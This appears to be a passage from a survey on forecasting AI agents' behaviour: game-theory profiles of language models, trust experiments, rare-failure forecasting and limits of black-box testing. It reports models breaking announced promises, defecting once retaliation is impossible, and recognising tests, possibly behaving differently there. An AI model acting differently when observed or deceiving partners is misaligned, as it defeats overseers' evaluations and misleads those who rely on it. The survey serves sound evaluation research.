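Most of the summaries so far come from theory, with a proof or formula connecting each number to an outcome. Researchers can also start with policies whose outcomes they already know and use a training algorithm to find a few measurements that predict those outcomes. With language models, they have mostly used the simpler method of recording how a model plays repeated games and treating the averages as its profile. Either kind of profile is useful for forecasting only if it also predicts outcomes outside the setting that produced it.

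### Policy fingerprints

Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Evaluation Networks*, introduced a way to predict a policy's *return*, the total reward it earns in one run of a task, from what it does in a few artificial situations. They call these situations *probing states*, and the policy's responses form its *fingerprint*. The method works as follows:

1. Collect many policies and measure the return of each.
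2. Fill a small number of probing states with random values.
3. Feed the probing states to each policy and record its actions.
4. Have a second neural network predict each policy's return from the recorded actions.
5. Adjust the second network and the probing states together to reduce the prediction error, then repeat from step 3.

Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, developed the method further. With K probing states s₁ to s_K and a predictor V, they look for the states and the predictor that minimise the average of

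[V(π(s₁), …, π(s_K)) − return of π]²

over the collected policies π. They compare this to a teacher who learns both which questions to ask and how to mark the answers.

The main tests used simulated robots, whose policies were neural networks with about 70,000 parameters. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, five probing states were enough to find a policy with a return of 2,790. For Walker, which has two legs, it took at least 50 probing states to find a policy with a return above 2,000.

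To test how much of a good policy the probing states capture, the researchers recorded the policy's actions in a few of those states and trained a new network to copy only those actions. For Swimmer, a snake-like robot, copying the actions in three states gave a return of 355, compared with 364 for the original policy. For Hopper, copying the actions in five states gave a return of 2,200. This presumably works because neural networks respond similarly to similar states, so the actions a network learns in a few states largely determine what it does in the states between them.

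Fingerprints also transferred between kinds of policy. A predictor trained on deep networks guided a much simpler linear policy to a return of 345, close to the 360 of the best network in its training data. In an image-recognition test, a predictor trained only on classifiers with at most 12% accuracy guided a new classifier to about 65% accuracy.

However, the predictor uses only a policy's actions in the probing states, so it gives the same forecast for any two policies that act alike in those states, even if a developer has trained one to behave well only there. Each predictor is also specific to one task, and finding the probing states takes a large collection of policies with known returns, which nobody has for a new kind of agent in a new market.

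### Forecasting from a reasoning trace

The fingerprint papers predate today's language-model agents and mainly used the method to improve policies. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) apply a related idea to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They trained other models, called *behaviour forecasters*, to read one such chain and predict what the reasoning model would do in other runs. One forecaster estimates how likely the reasoning model is to repeat its answer, and another estimates how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt. To get training data, they ran the reasoning model ten times on each prompt and, for the second forecaster, ten times on each version of the prompt with a part removed.

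With Qwen3.5-2B as the target model, the forecaster's predictions of repetition had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the measured rates, where 1 means the cases were ranked in exactly the right order and 0 means the ranking was no better than chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both much larger models, scored only 0.22 and 0.27 when given the same traces. For dependence on parts of the prompt, the forecaster scored 0.65, GPT-5.4 scored 0.42 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52.

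Levy and colleagues also tested transfer, using a different target, OLMo-3-7B-Think. They trained each forecaster on two datasets and tested it on a third, before and after up to about 600 steps of extra training on the new data:

| New dataset | Dependence on prompt: before | After | Repetition: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Logic problems | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
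| Mathematical word problems | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Before the extra training, the forecaster predicted repetition on the logic problems no better than chance. Much of what it had learned evidently applied only to the kinds of question it had already seen. Each forecast also covers only one prompt. In a long interaction, each answer changes the next prompt, so a tester would have to forecast the prompts as well.

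### Conditional cooperation rates

Most profiles of language models in repeated games use the four cooperation probabilities or something close to them. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. In six, two language models played alongside ten standard strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The last had three language models, a random player and a Bayesian algorithm that estimates which strategy its opponent is using. Each tournament ran in phases, and successful agents had more copies in the next phase. The language models made 31,949 decisions in all. Each prompt gave the moves so far and the probability that the match would end after that round.

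These are the cooperation rates for the more advanced models, which are now several generations old:

| Model | Tournament | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% chance of ending | 0.992 | 0.155 | 0.333 | 0.089 |
| | 25% chance | 0.995 | 0.185 | 0.559 | 0.160 |
| | 75% chance | 1.000 | 0.167 | – | – |
| | 10%, with a random player added each phase | 0.993 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.116 |
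| | 10%, three language models | 0.996 | 0.473 | 0.323 | 0.163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% chance of ending | 0.992 | 0.034 | 0.202 | 0.083 |
| | 25% chance | 0.981 | 0.017 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| | 75% chance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 10%, with a random player added each phase | 0.991 | 0.110 | 0.188 | 0.065 |
| | 10%, three language models | 0.992 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.151 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10%, three language models | 0.987 | 0.626 | 0.647 | 0.397 |

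Gemini's profile from the tournament where matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round would have been useless for predicting what happened when the chance was 75%. Its overall cooperation rate fell from 85% to 2%, while GPT-4o mini's rose from 88% to 96%. In the 75% tournament, Gemini spread to two-thirds of the population and GPT-4o mini died out. In a sample of the models' written explanations from that tournament, 146 of Gemini's 148 mentioned how long the match might last, compared with 3 of GPT-4o mini's 10. To account for this, a tester could measure a separate profile for each chance of ending.

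A change of counterparts is harder to allow for. In two tournaments with the same 10% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini differed in how often it cooperated right after being exploited. It did so 16% of the time in the standard tournament and 47% of the time in the one with three language models. If the four probabilities fully described its policy, they would not depend on who else was playing. Some of the difference may be chance, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once and the language models rarely exploited each other.

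The order of the two models was more stable. In every tournament with rates for both, GPT-4o mini was more likely than Gemini to cooperate after any round that included a defection. A forecaster could therefore have predicted which model would be more forgiving, but not how forgiving it would be.

Even if the rates were stable, they would be a weak basis for long-run forecasts. If two copies of GPT-4o mini played forever with the profile from the 10% tournament, they would cooperate in about 59% of rounds. If the rate after mutual cooperation were 0.998 instead of 0.992, they would cooperate in 84%. At the measured rate, mutual cooperation breaks down about once every 63 rounds, and no match in the tournaments lasted more than 30 rounds.

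Rates may change with the counterpart partly because models try to identify whom they are playing. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Chaipat, Das and Dube (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that saw the last ten rounds before each move. They stopped its reasoning after each sentence and asked it to identify the counterpart's strategy and choose a move. Its answer about the strategy generally settled before its choice of move.

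In one game against a player who always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. A tester who recorded only the first seven rounds would have estimated its probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation as 1. The model was also slow to correct mistaken beliefs about the other player. Against tit-for-tat, it ended almost half of the rounds with the wrong belief, often mistaking its counterpart for a player who always defects and defecting in response. Its play depended on a belief formed over many rounds, which a tester can't infer from the last round alone.

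### Separating reactions to one's own moves from reactions to the partner's

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* splits the four probabilities into an average level and three contrasts. In the notation used earlier, these are:

- Base level: (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄)/4
- Reciprocity: (p₁ + p₃ − p₂ − p₄)/2, the effect of the partner's last move
- Persistence: (p₁ + p₂ − p₃ − p₄)/2, the effect of the agent's own last move
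- Matching: (p₁ + p₄ − p₂ − p₃)/2, the effect of both players having made the same move

The split loses no information, since the four new numbers determine the old ones, and it makes profiles easier to compare. Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1 and zero persistence and matching, while win-stay, lose-shift has a matching of 1 and zero reciprocity and persistence.

The study covered five models, one each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok families. Each played 2,000 ten-round games against copies of itself. Persistence was larger than reciprocity in all five, though only modestly for Claude. Qwen's reciprocity was negative, so it cooperated less after its partner cooperated.

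Subtracting one formula from the other shows that persistence exceeds reciprocity exactly when p₂ is larger than p₃, that is, when an agent cooperates more after being exploited than after exploiting. The rates from Payne and Alloui-Cros can therefore serve as a check:

| Model and tournament | Base level | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, standard strategies | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
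| GPT-4o mini, three language models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard strategies | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, three language models | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, three language models | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

Reciprocity is larger in four of the five rows, and for GPT-4o mini the order depends on the tournament. So the finding that models respond more to their own moves may hold for the newer models or for play against copies, but it doesn't hold for language models in general.

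Some of the persistence may also come from pooling different agents. Suppose half of a group cooperate 90% of the time whatever happens, and the other half 10%. An agent that has just cooperated probably belongs to the cooperative half, so in the pooled data agents cooperate 82% of the time after cooperating and 18% after defecting. Measured persistence is then 0.64, although no agent reacts to its own moves. In the study, half of the agents were instructed to be cooperative and half to be selfish, and for some models the instruction made a very large difference.

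### Payoff scale, instructions and language

The same study mainly tested whether rescaling the penalties in a game changes behaviour. The prompt described a criminal interrogation with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, and the researchers multiplied all four by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. Like changing from dollars to cents, this leaves every incentive the same, so in theory an agent that cares only about minimising its penalty should play as before.

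All five models changed their behaviour. The table gives the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. It also shows, in percentage points, how much more a model cooperated when the prompt described it as cooperative rather than selfish. The "small" scales are those where no penalty was above 1.

| Model | Cooperation across scales | Effect of "cooperative", small penalties | Effect, larger penalties |
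|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37–45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44–68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68–87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40–49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27–91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok would appear to defect consistently at one penalty scale and cooperate reliably at another. The effect of the instructions is even harder to predict. At small penalties, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. The cause is unknown. The possible explanations the researchers suggest include that models handle numbers below 1 differently or that some companies' training produced the reversed response.

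Some models became more cooperative as the penalties grew and others became less so, so an average over models would hide most of these changes. The kind of play also changed. In 18% of Claude's games at small penalties, exactly one of four standard strategies fitted its play, compared with 4% at larger penalties.

The prompts were in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. In every model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in the most sensitive language as in the least sensitive. Language may not be the only cause, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts described penalties but told the model to maximise its reward. A real deployment could easily contain a similar small inconsistency, so a profile is most likely to be useful if the tester measures it with the same amounts, instructions and language that the agent will encounter in use.

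### Providers, generations and final rounds

The broadest comparison so far is by Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. It covers 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, with 826,990 decisions. The models were similar in games of coordination and strategic reasoning but very different in how often they cooperated:

| Model | Cooperates overall | After partner cooperates | After partner defects |
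|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

One model, Llama 3.3 70B, cooperated more after a defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%), so a counterpart could profit by defecting against it.

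The overall rates are not quite comparable, because the models faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other as well as scripted strategies, while nine frontier models played only scripted strategies, with one trial per condition. The two Claude Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and the four larger Claude models about 70%. Affonso suggests that cooperation rises with capability, but the Haiku models were in the first group and the larger models in the second, so part of the gap may come from their opponents. The conditional rates are better evidence of differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 93% of its opponents' cooperative moves and GPT-5 Nano after 2%, and a different mix of opponents is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

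A model's profile predicted the behaviour of its successors poorly. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. A company that tested an agent and then upgraded its underlying model could therefore have an agent that negotiates very differently from the one it tested.

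The games had a known last round, the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in every round up to the ninth but never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. A forecaster who knew only Gemini's average cooperation rate would expect it to cooperate about half the time at the end of a contract. Affonso interprets Claude's behaviour as cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that these models may not have reasoned backwards from the last round.

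A model's cooperation rate partly predicted its behaviour in other games. Trust followed a similar pattern to cooperation, with GPT-5 Nano scoring 0.03 on an index of how much a player entrusts to its partner and Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 0.66. In bargaining games, however, models demanded between 32% and 51% of the total regardless of their cooperation rate. Affonso concludes that cooperation and toughness in bargaining are separate traits. That may be too strong, since the paper also reports that Claude models demanded less than OpenAI's newest ones. Still, cooperation did not predict bargaining well enough for an auditor to skip testing bargaining itself.

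### Broken promises

A profile can also predict badly because opposite actions can produce the same rate. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had language models play six games in groups of five, with ten rounds per game. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its actual move. The researchers counted how often the move differed from the announcement.

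In the Diner's Dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill, so each gains by ordering an expensive meal, but all would be better off if everyone ordered a cheap one. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about what they would order 96.7% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick agents 98.4%, but the GPT agents averaged a payoff of 2.00 and the Llama agents 2.99. The GPT agents ordered expensive meals, while the Llama agents announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones. Payoffs therefore can't be predicted from the promise-breaking rate alone, even within one game.

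How often a model broke its word differed from game to game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but it broke its word 62% of the time in a game where somebody has to volunteer to accept a lower reward. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15% to 97% across games.

The rate of broken promises in the first round also did not reliably predict the rate in later rounds. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke all of its promises in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to more than 30% within five rounds. In other cases, such as GPT-5.2 in the Diner's Dilemma, the rate hardly changed.

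In groups that mixed different models, some models treated announcements as commitments and others as empty talk, which produced payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Shi and colleagues conclude that developers have to test the actual combination of models, because the behaviour of each model alone doesn't predict the group's result.

### How trust forms and breaks

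*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how much an agent will pay to check a teammate's work. Four agents must escape a room by submitting a four-part password, and each agent has a puzzle that gives one part. An agent can pay a coin to see and solve another agent's puzzle. It can also volunteer a complete password, but it dies if any part is wrong. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Survivors of a successful escape keep their remaining coins.

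Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and a script controlled the fourth. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version that remembered nothing from earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game and the average number of coins each agent kept:

| Model | Checks: no memory | Checks: reliable teammate | Checks: one early failure | Coins: reliable teammate | Coins: two early failures |
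|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.80 | 2.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.79 | 1.92 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.44 | 2.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.39 | 2.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.08 | 2.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

With a reliable teammate, the four larger models checked about 60% to 85% less than their versions without memory. A teammate's failure in the first game eliminated this reduction for Gemini 3.1 Pro, shrank it for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus, and did not change how much Claude Sonnet checked. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also directed more of their checks at the teammate that had failed, while the Claude models kept checking everyone.

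The number of failures wasn't enough to predict how Claude Sonnet reacted, because their timing also mattered. When the scripted agent failed in the first two games, Sonnet directed 57% of its later checks at that agent. When the two failures came in games 1 and 5, the share was 24%, about what it would be if Sonnet checked all four puzzles equally. Sonnet made nearly the same total number of checks in both cases, so the timing affected how it distributed them.

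Trust recovered more slowly after a failure than it had first grown. Most models checked less as the teammate's good record grew again, but within the eleven games their checking didn't fall to the level of a team with no failures.

A model's performance with a reliable teammate only partly predicted its performance with an unreliable one. GPT-5.1 kept the most coins in all six conditions and Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost tied for first with a reliable teammate, came fifth of six after two early failures. These rankings rest on five to ten runs per condition in one game with simple arithmetic puzzles. Chen argues that developers could measure such tendencies before deployment. The method is practical enough for that, but nobody has yet shown that a model's results in the escape room predict how it treats colleagues in a real workflow.

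### Measuring properties instead of play

Cecilia Elena Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that more experiments of this kind are unlikely to help much. Simple games leave out too much to support conclusions about real deployments, and in complicated games it is hard to separate willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability. Models' choices also change with wording that is irrelevant to the incentives, and their training data probably includes discussions of the famous games. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

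Another objection is that today's models are not very strategic. An agent may cooperate because it failed to notice that it would gain more by defecting. That result would be falsely reassuring, since a more capable successor might notice.

Tilli proposes to study the properties that produce cooperation or conflict. The list has 27 of them in five groups:

- basic motives, such as altruism, spite and how much the agent values the future
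- understanding of itself and others, including whether it can judge who is trustworthy
- communication and commitment, including whether it keeps promises at a cost to itself
- response to social norms, such as whether it punishes others for breaking them
- strategic ability, including how easily others can exploit it

Researchers would study how each property affects the outcome of interactions and measure how strongly a given agent has it. They could test one property in many different tasks, and so rule out effects of wording or reasoning ability. As an example of a property's effect on outcomes, the article cites an experiment in which agents managed a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

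The evidence on payoff scale and wording supports the criticism of toy games, but the listed properties may be just as unstable. Keeping promises is one of them, and Shi and colleagues found that the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break most of its promises in another. An average over many tasks would describe the model more reliably, but it might predict behaviour poorly in any particular task.

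Unlike the four cooperation probabilities, a list of properties also has no formula that turns it into an outcome. If two agents score 0.8 for altruism and 0.3 for exploitability, nobody can yet calculate what they will earn from each other over a thousand rounds. Tilli partly accepts this objection, acknowledging that the results may depend on exactly how researchers define each property and recommending simulations to check whether agents with given properties produce the predicted outcomes.

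Such a check would need predictions made in advance. Researchers could measure the properties in one set of tasks, predict the results of long interactions in another, and compare the errors with those of a simple baseline, such as each model's average cooperation rate. Faccio and colleagues' fingerprints are a useful precedent because training kept only the test situations that helped to predict the return. Researchers chose the properties on the list, like most measures of language models in games, because they are easy to interpret or seem important. They have not yet shown that these properties predict long-run outcomes better than the baseline does.

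## How much behaviour must be observed, and what samples cannot show

Every profile is an estimate from a limited number of observations, and a small error in it can cause a large error in the long-run forecast, as it did for Ann and Bob and for GPT-4o mini.

### How repetition enlarges estimation error

Take a reactive agent that cooperates with probability q = 0.02 after a defection. By the reactive formula, two copies of it cooperate in q/(1 − p + q) of rounds in the long run, where p is the probability of cooperating after a cooperation:

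| p | Defects after a cooperation | Long-run cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1 time in 50 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 1 time in 100 | 67% |
| 0.995 | 1 time in 200 | 80% |

The result depends on the ratio of how often an agent breaks off cooperation to how often it restores it, and both events are rare. Near p = 0.99, the formula multiplies a small error in p by about 22.

To estimate p to within 0.005 with 95% confidence, a tester needs

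n ≈ 1.96² × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.005² ≈ 1,500 observations,

and only rounds that follow a cooperation by the counterpart count. Even then, the forecast could lie anywhere between 57% and 80%.

Counting cooperative moves while two copies play each other doesn't avoid the problem. Along each thread of replies, a run of cooperation lasts about 100 moves and a run of defection about 50, so successive moves add little new information. Measuring the 67% cooperation rate to within five percentage points therefore takes about 11,000 rounds, compared with 170 if the moves were independent.

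A spotless record also leaves the long-run cooperation rate uncertain. Suppose the agent cooperates in all 300 rounds that follow a cooperation. An agent that defects in 1% of such rounds would produce this record about one time in 20, so the tester can't confidently rule out p = 0.99. With q = 0.02, long-run cooperation could be anywhere from 67% to 100%.

Measuring q is even harder, because a cooperative agent rarely meets a defection in ordinary use. Estimating q to within 0.005 takes about 3,000 defections, which means watching 600,000 rounds if ordinary counterparts defect once in 200 rounds. The tester therefore needs a scripted counterpart that defects on purpose. A truly reactive agent responds to a staged defection as it would to a natural one. But a language model may respond differently to a stranger who defects repeatedly than to an old partner who defects once, so the scripted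 defections should resemble those the agent will meet in use.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

When a single failure can do irreversible damage, the useful forecast is whether it will happen at all during a deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for estimating this from tests in which the failure never occurs.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a safe answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*. It can be measured even when it is tiny, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text. The forecast then works as follows:

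1. Measure the elicitation probability P of each query in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln P), which rises with P.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, find the share S of test queries that score at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n to find the score that one query in n should reach. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries in deployment.

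The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which ln S is nearly linear at high scores.

The line implies that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln P by the same factor. Suppose that factor is 0.75, and the worst query in 100 has −ln P = 12:

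| Number of queries | −ln P for the worst query | Chance that it produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 0.12% |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 0.63% |

A tester with 1,000 queries can measure the first two rows and forecast the others.

Many small risks can also add up to a large one. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk by drawing simulated queries from the fitted distribution.

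The main test used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 from samples of 100 to 1,000. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of those that used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to the whole sample.

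The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders on average. The fit uses only ten points, so one unusual query can tilt the line.

The method did better on a second task, in which the researchers varied a model's instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions on topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the worst-case probability was 0.05. The researchers acknowledge that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

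Later papers build on the same idea. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tests forecasts on 7,725 queries, split into a test set (30%) and a simulated deployment (70%). *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model to make extreme-value forecasts of its risk more accurate.

All these forecasts require future queries to resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues draw the test and deployment queries from the same source, but warn that real attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. The resemblance is even less likely to hold for an agent in a long relationship, because its earlier actions affect what it is asked later. The method is therefore better suited to many separate conversations than to one very long one.

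### Conditions that are rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong a tester can be when that assumption fails. The tester has *black-box access*, meaning they can send inputs to a model and see its outputs but can't look inside it. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow and then goes to an owner who lives where it nearly always snows.

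Let ε be the share of tests that meet some condition, such as snow, and δ the share of actual use that meets it. Let L be the extra harm that an unsafe system does when the condition holds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Now compare two systems that behave identically except under this condition, where one is safe and the other isn't. In m random tests, the chance that none meets the condition is (1 − ε)^m. The results then look the same for both systems, so the tester has to give both the same estimate, although their true risks differ by δL. Whatever the estimate is, the two errors add up to at least δL. The expected error, averaged over the two systems, is therefore at least (δL/2)(1 − ε)^m. Srivastava's proof takes a different route and gives a floor half as high:

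expected error for at least one of the systems ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

For a condition that one test in 1,000 meets, this gives the following, if the condition covers half of actual use and L is 1:

| Random tests | Chance of meeting the condition at least once | Srivastava's floor on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.05 |
| 2,996 | 95% | 0.006 |
| 4,606 | 99% | 0.001 |

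It takes about 3,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the condition at least once, and seeing it once may not reveal the problem. If the system fails in only 10% of the cases where the condition holds, 3,000 tests have a 74% chance of showing no failure. It takes about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

In a repeated game, a tester who always cooperates never sees how the agent responds to defection, so ε is zero for that response and no number of rounds is enough.

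Srivastava also considers testers who choose each test based on earlier results, and proves a lower bound of (εL/4)(1 − mε) on their worst-case error. This bound is much weaker, at about 0.0002 for ε = 0.001, L = 1 and m = 100 tests, because in this version of the problem the condition is on average as rare in use as it is in tests. The proof also assumes that the tester has no clue about where the condition lies. Someone who suspects that snow is a problem can test in snow, and 100 such tests provide as many relevant observations as 100,000 random ones. Testers can therefore do better by listing the conditions that the agent will meet in use and testing each one deliberately, though this doesn't help with conditions that nobody has thought of.

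### Predicting behaviour in a changed environment

Sometimes a new condition doesn't exist yet, so testers have to infer what the agent would do in it from its behaviour in known settings. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out exactly when this is possible for a single decision.

A fixed policy, such as a memory-one agent's four probabilities, stays the same whoever the agent meets. Bellot and colleagues instead consider an agent that chooses whatever it believes will work best, so its choices may change when its circumstances do. They assume that the agent's beliefs about the known setting are accurate and that the tester can see how well each option works there. Prediction is still difficult because many different sets of beliefs fit the same observations and lead to different choices once something changes.

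The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the known setting, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Among them, B always works and A works half the time. If the AI moves to a clinic where another drug gives every patient healthy blood pressure, the earlier observations don't establish that it will choose B, because they contain no information about how the other 60% of patients would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were healthy. The AI may believe that A would work for all of them and B for none. The difference between B's expected success rate and A's would then be 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the AI would choose A. If it believed that B would work for all of them and A for none, the difference would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8, and it would choose B.

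In a simple case like this one, where the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure and the AI knows nothing else about the patient, their condition reduces to one line. Let s be the share of known cases that already looked like the new setting, and g the better option's advantage in those cases. The tester can rule out the worse option exactly when

s(1 + g) > 1.

With g = 0.5, s has to be above 67%, but here it is only 40%. Even if one option always works and the other never does, s has to be above 50%.

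Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range of beliefs it could hold. If an intervention will change two things at once, for instance, it helps to have seen the agent where one of them had already changed. However, Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that something has changed and the tester doesn't know how it changed, the tester can't rule out any choice the agent might make.

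The result also depends on knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. In the medical example, the AI might pursue its own notion of health, which only partly matches the outcome doctors measure. If at least 90% of the measured successes are also successes by the AI's notion, the lower limit on B's expected advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the tester knows nothing about how the AI's notion relates to the measured outcome, the limit is −1, the lowest possible value.

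These limits allow for every set of beliefs that fits the data, including some strange ones. A tester who knows more about how the agent reasons, or about which causes affect which outcomes, can rule out some of these sets and forecast more precisely. Without such knowledge, confidence about behaviour in a new setting comes from assumptions about the agent rather than from the transcripts.

### Tests that models recognise

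A test is a different environment from actual use, and many models can tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The chance that a model rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one ranged from 76% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

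Williams and colleagues found an even sharper difference with GPT-5.2. When they asked it directly, it labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It missed about one of roughly 10,000 transcripts from tests for scheming. It seems to have relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

Neither result shows that models think about this without prompting, or act on it. Testers can check the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. In the scheming tests, such remarks appeared in 27% of GPT-5.2's transcripts, compared with 0.02% of real conversations. But a lack of such remarks is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed the test. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of being evaluated and doesn't always put it into words.

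In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a difference between test prompts and real ones in the internal activity of six open-weight models. Every model had at least one layer where a simple linear measure separated the two better than chance. Yet at least 94% of each model's answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness, and the internal measure hardly predicted which answers did. The test prompts came from published benchmarks and the real ones from a collection of chats, so the measure may partly reflect differences in style.

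Some evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the internal activity associated with this awareness. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

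Even a small difference between an agent's behaviour in tests and in use could matter in repeated interaction. Suppose the agent from the start of this section defects after a cooperation 0.5% of the time when it recognises a test and 2% of the time otherwise. The tester would forecast 80% cooperation between two copies, but users would see 50%. More tests of the same kind would make the tester more confident in the forecast without correcting it.

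A better remedy is to make tests that resemble real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, it classified only 5.1% of the results as tests, about the same as for real traffic. Agents that use tools are harder to test this way, because the test has to simulate files, websites and other services. For coding agents, they had a language model simulate the tools' responses and asked another model to judge which session in each pair was real. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had little supporting information, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when it had access to the original session, the code and records of past tool use.

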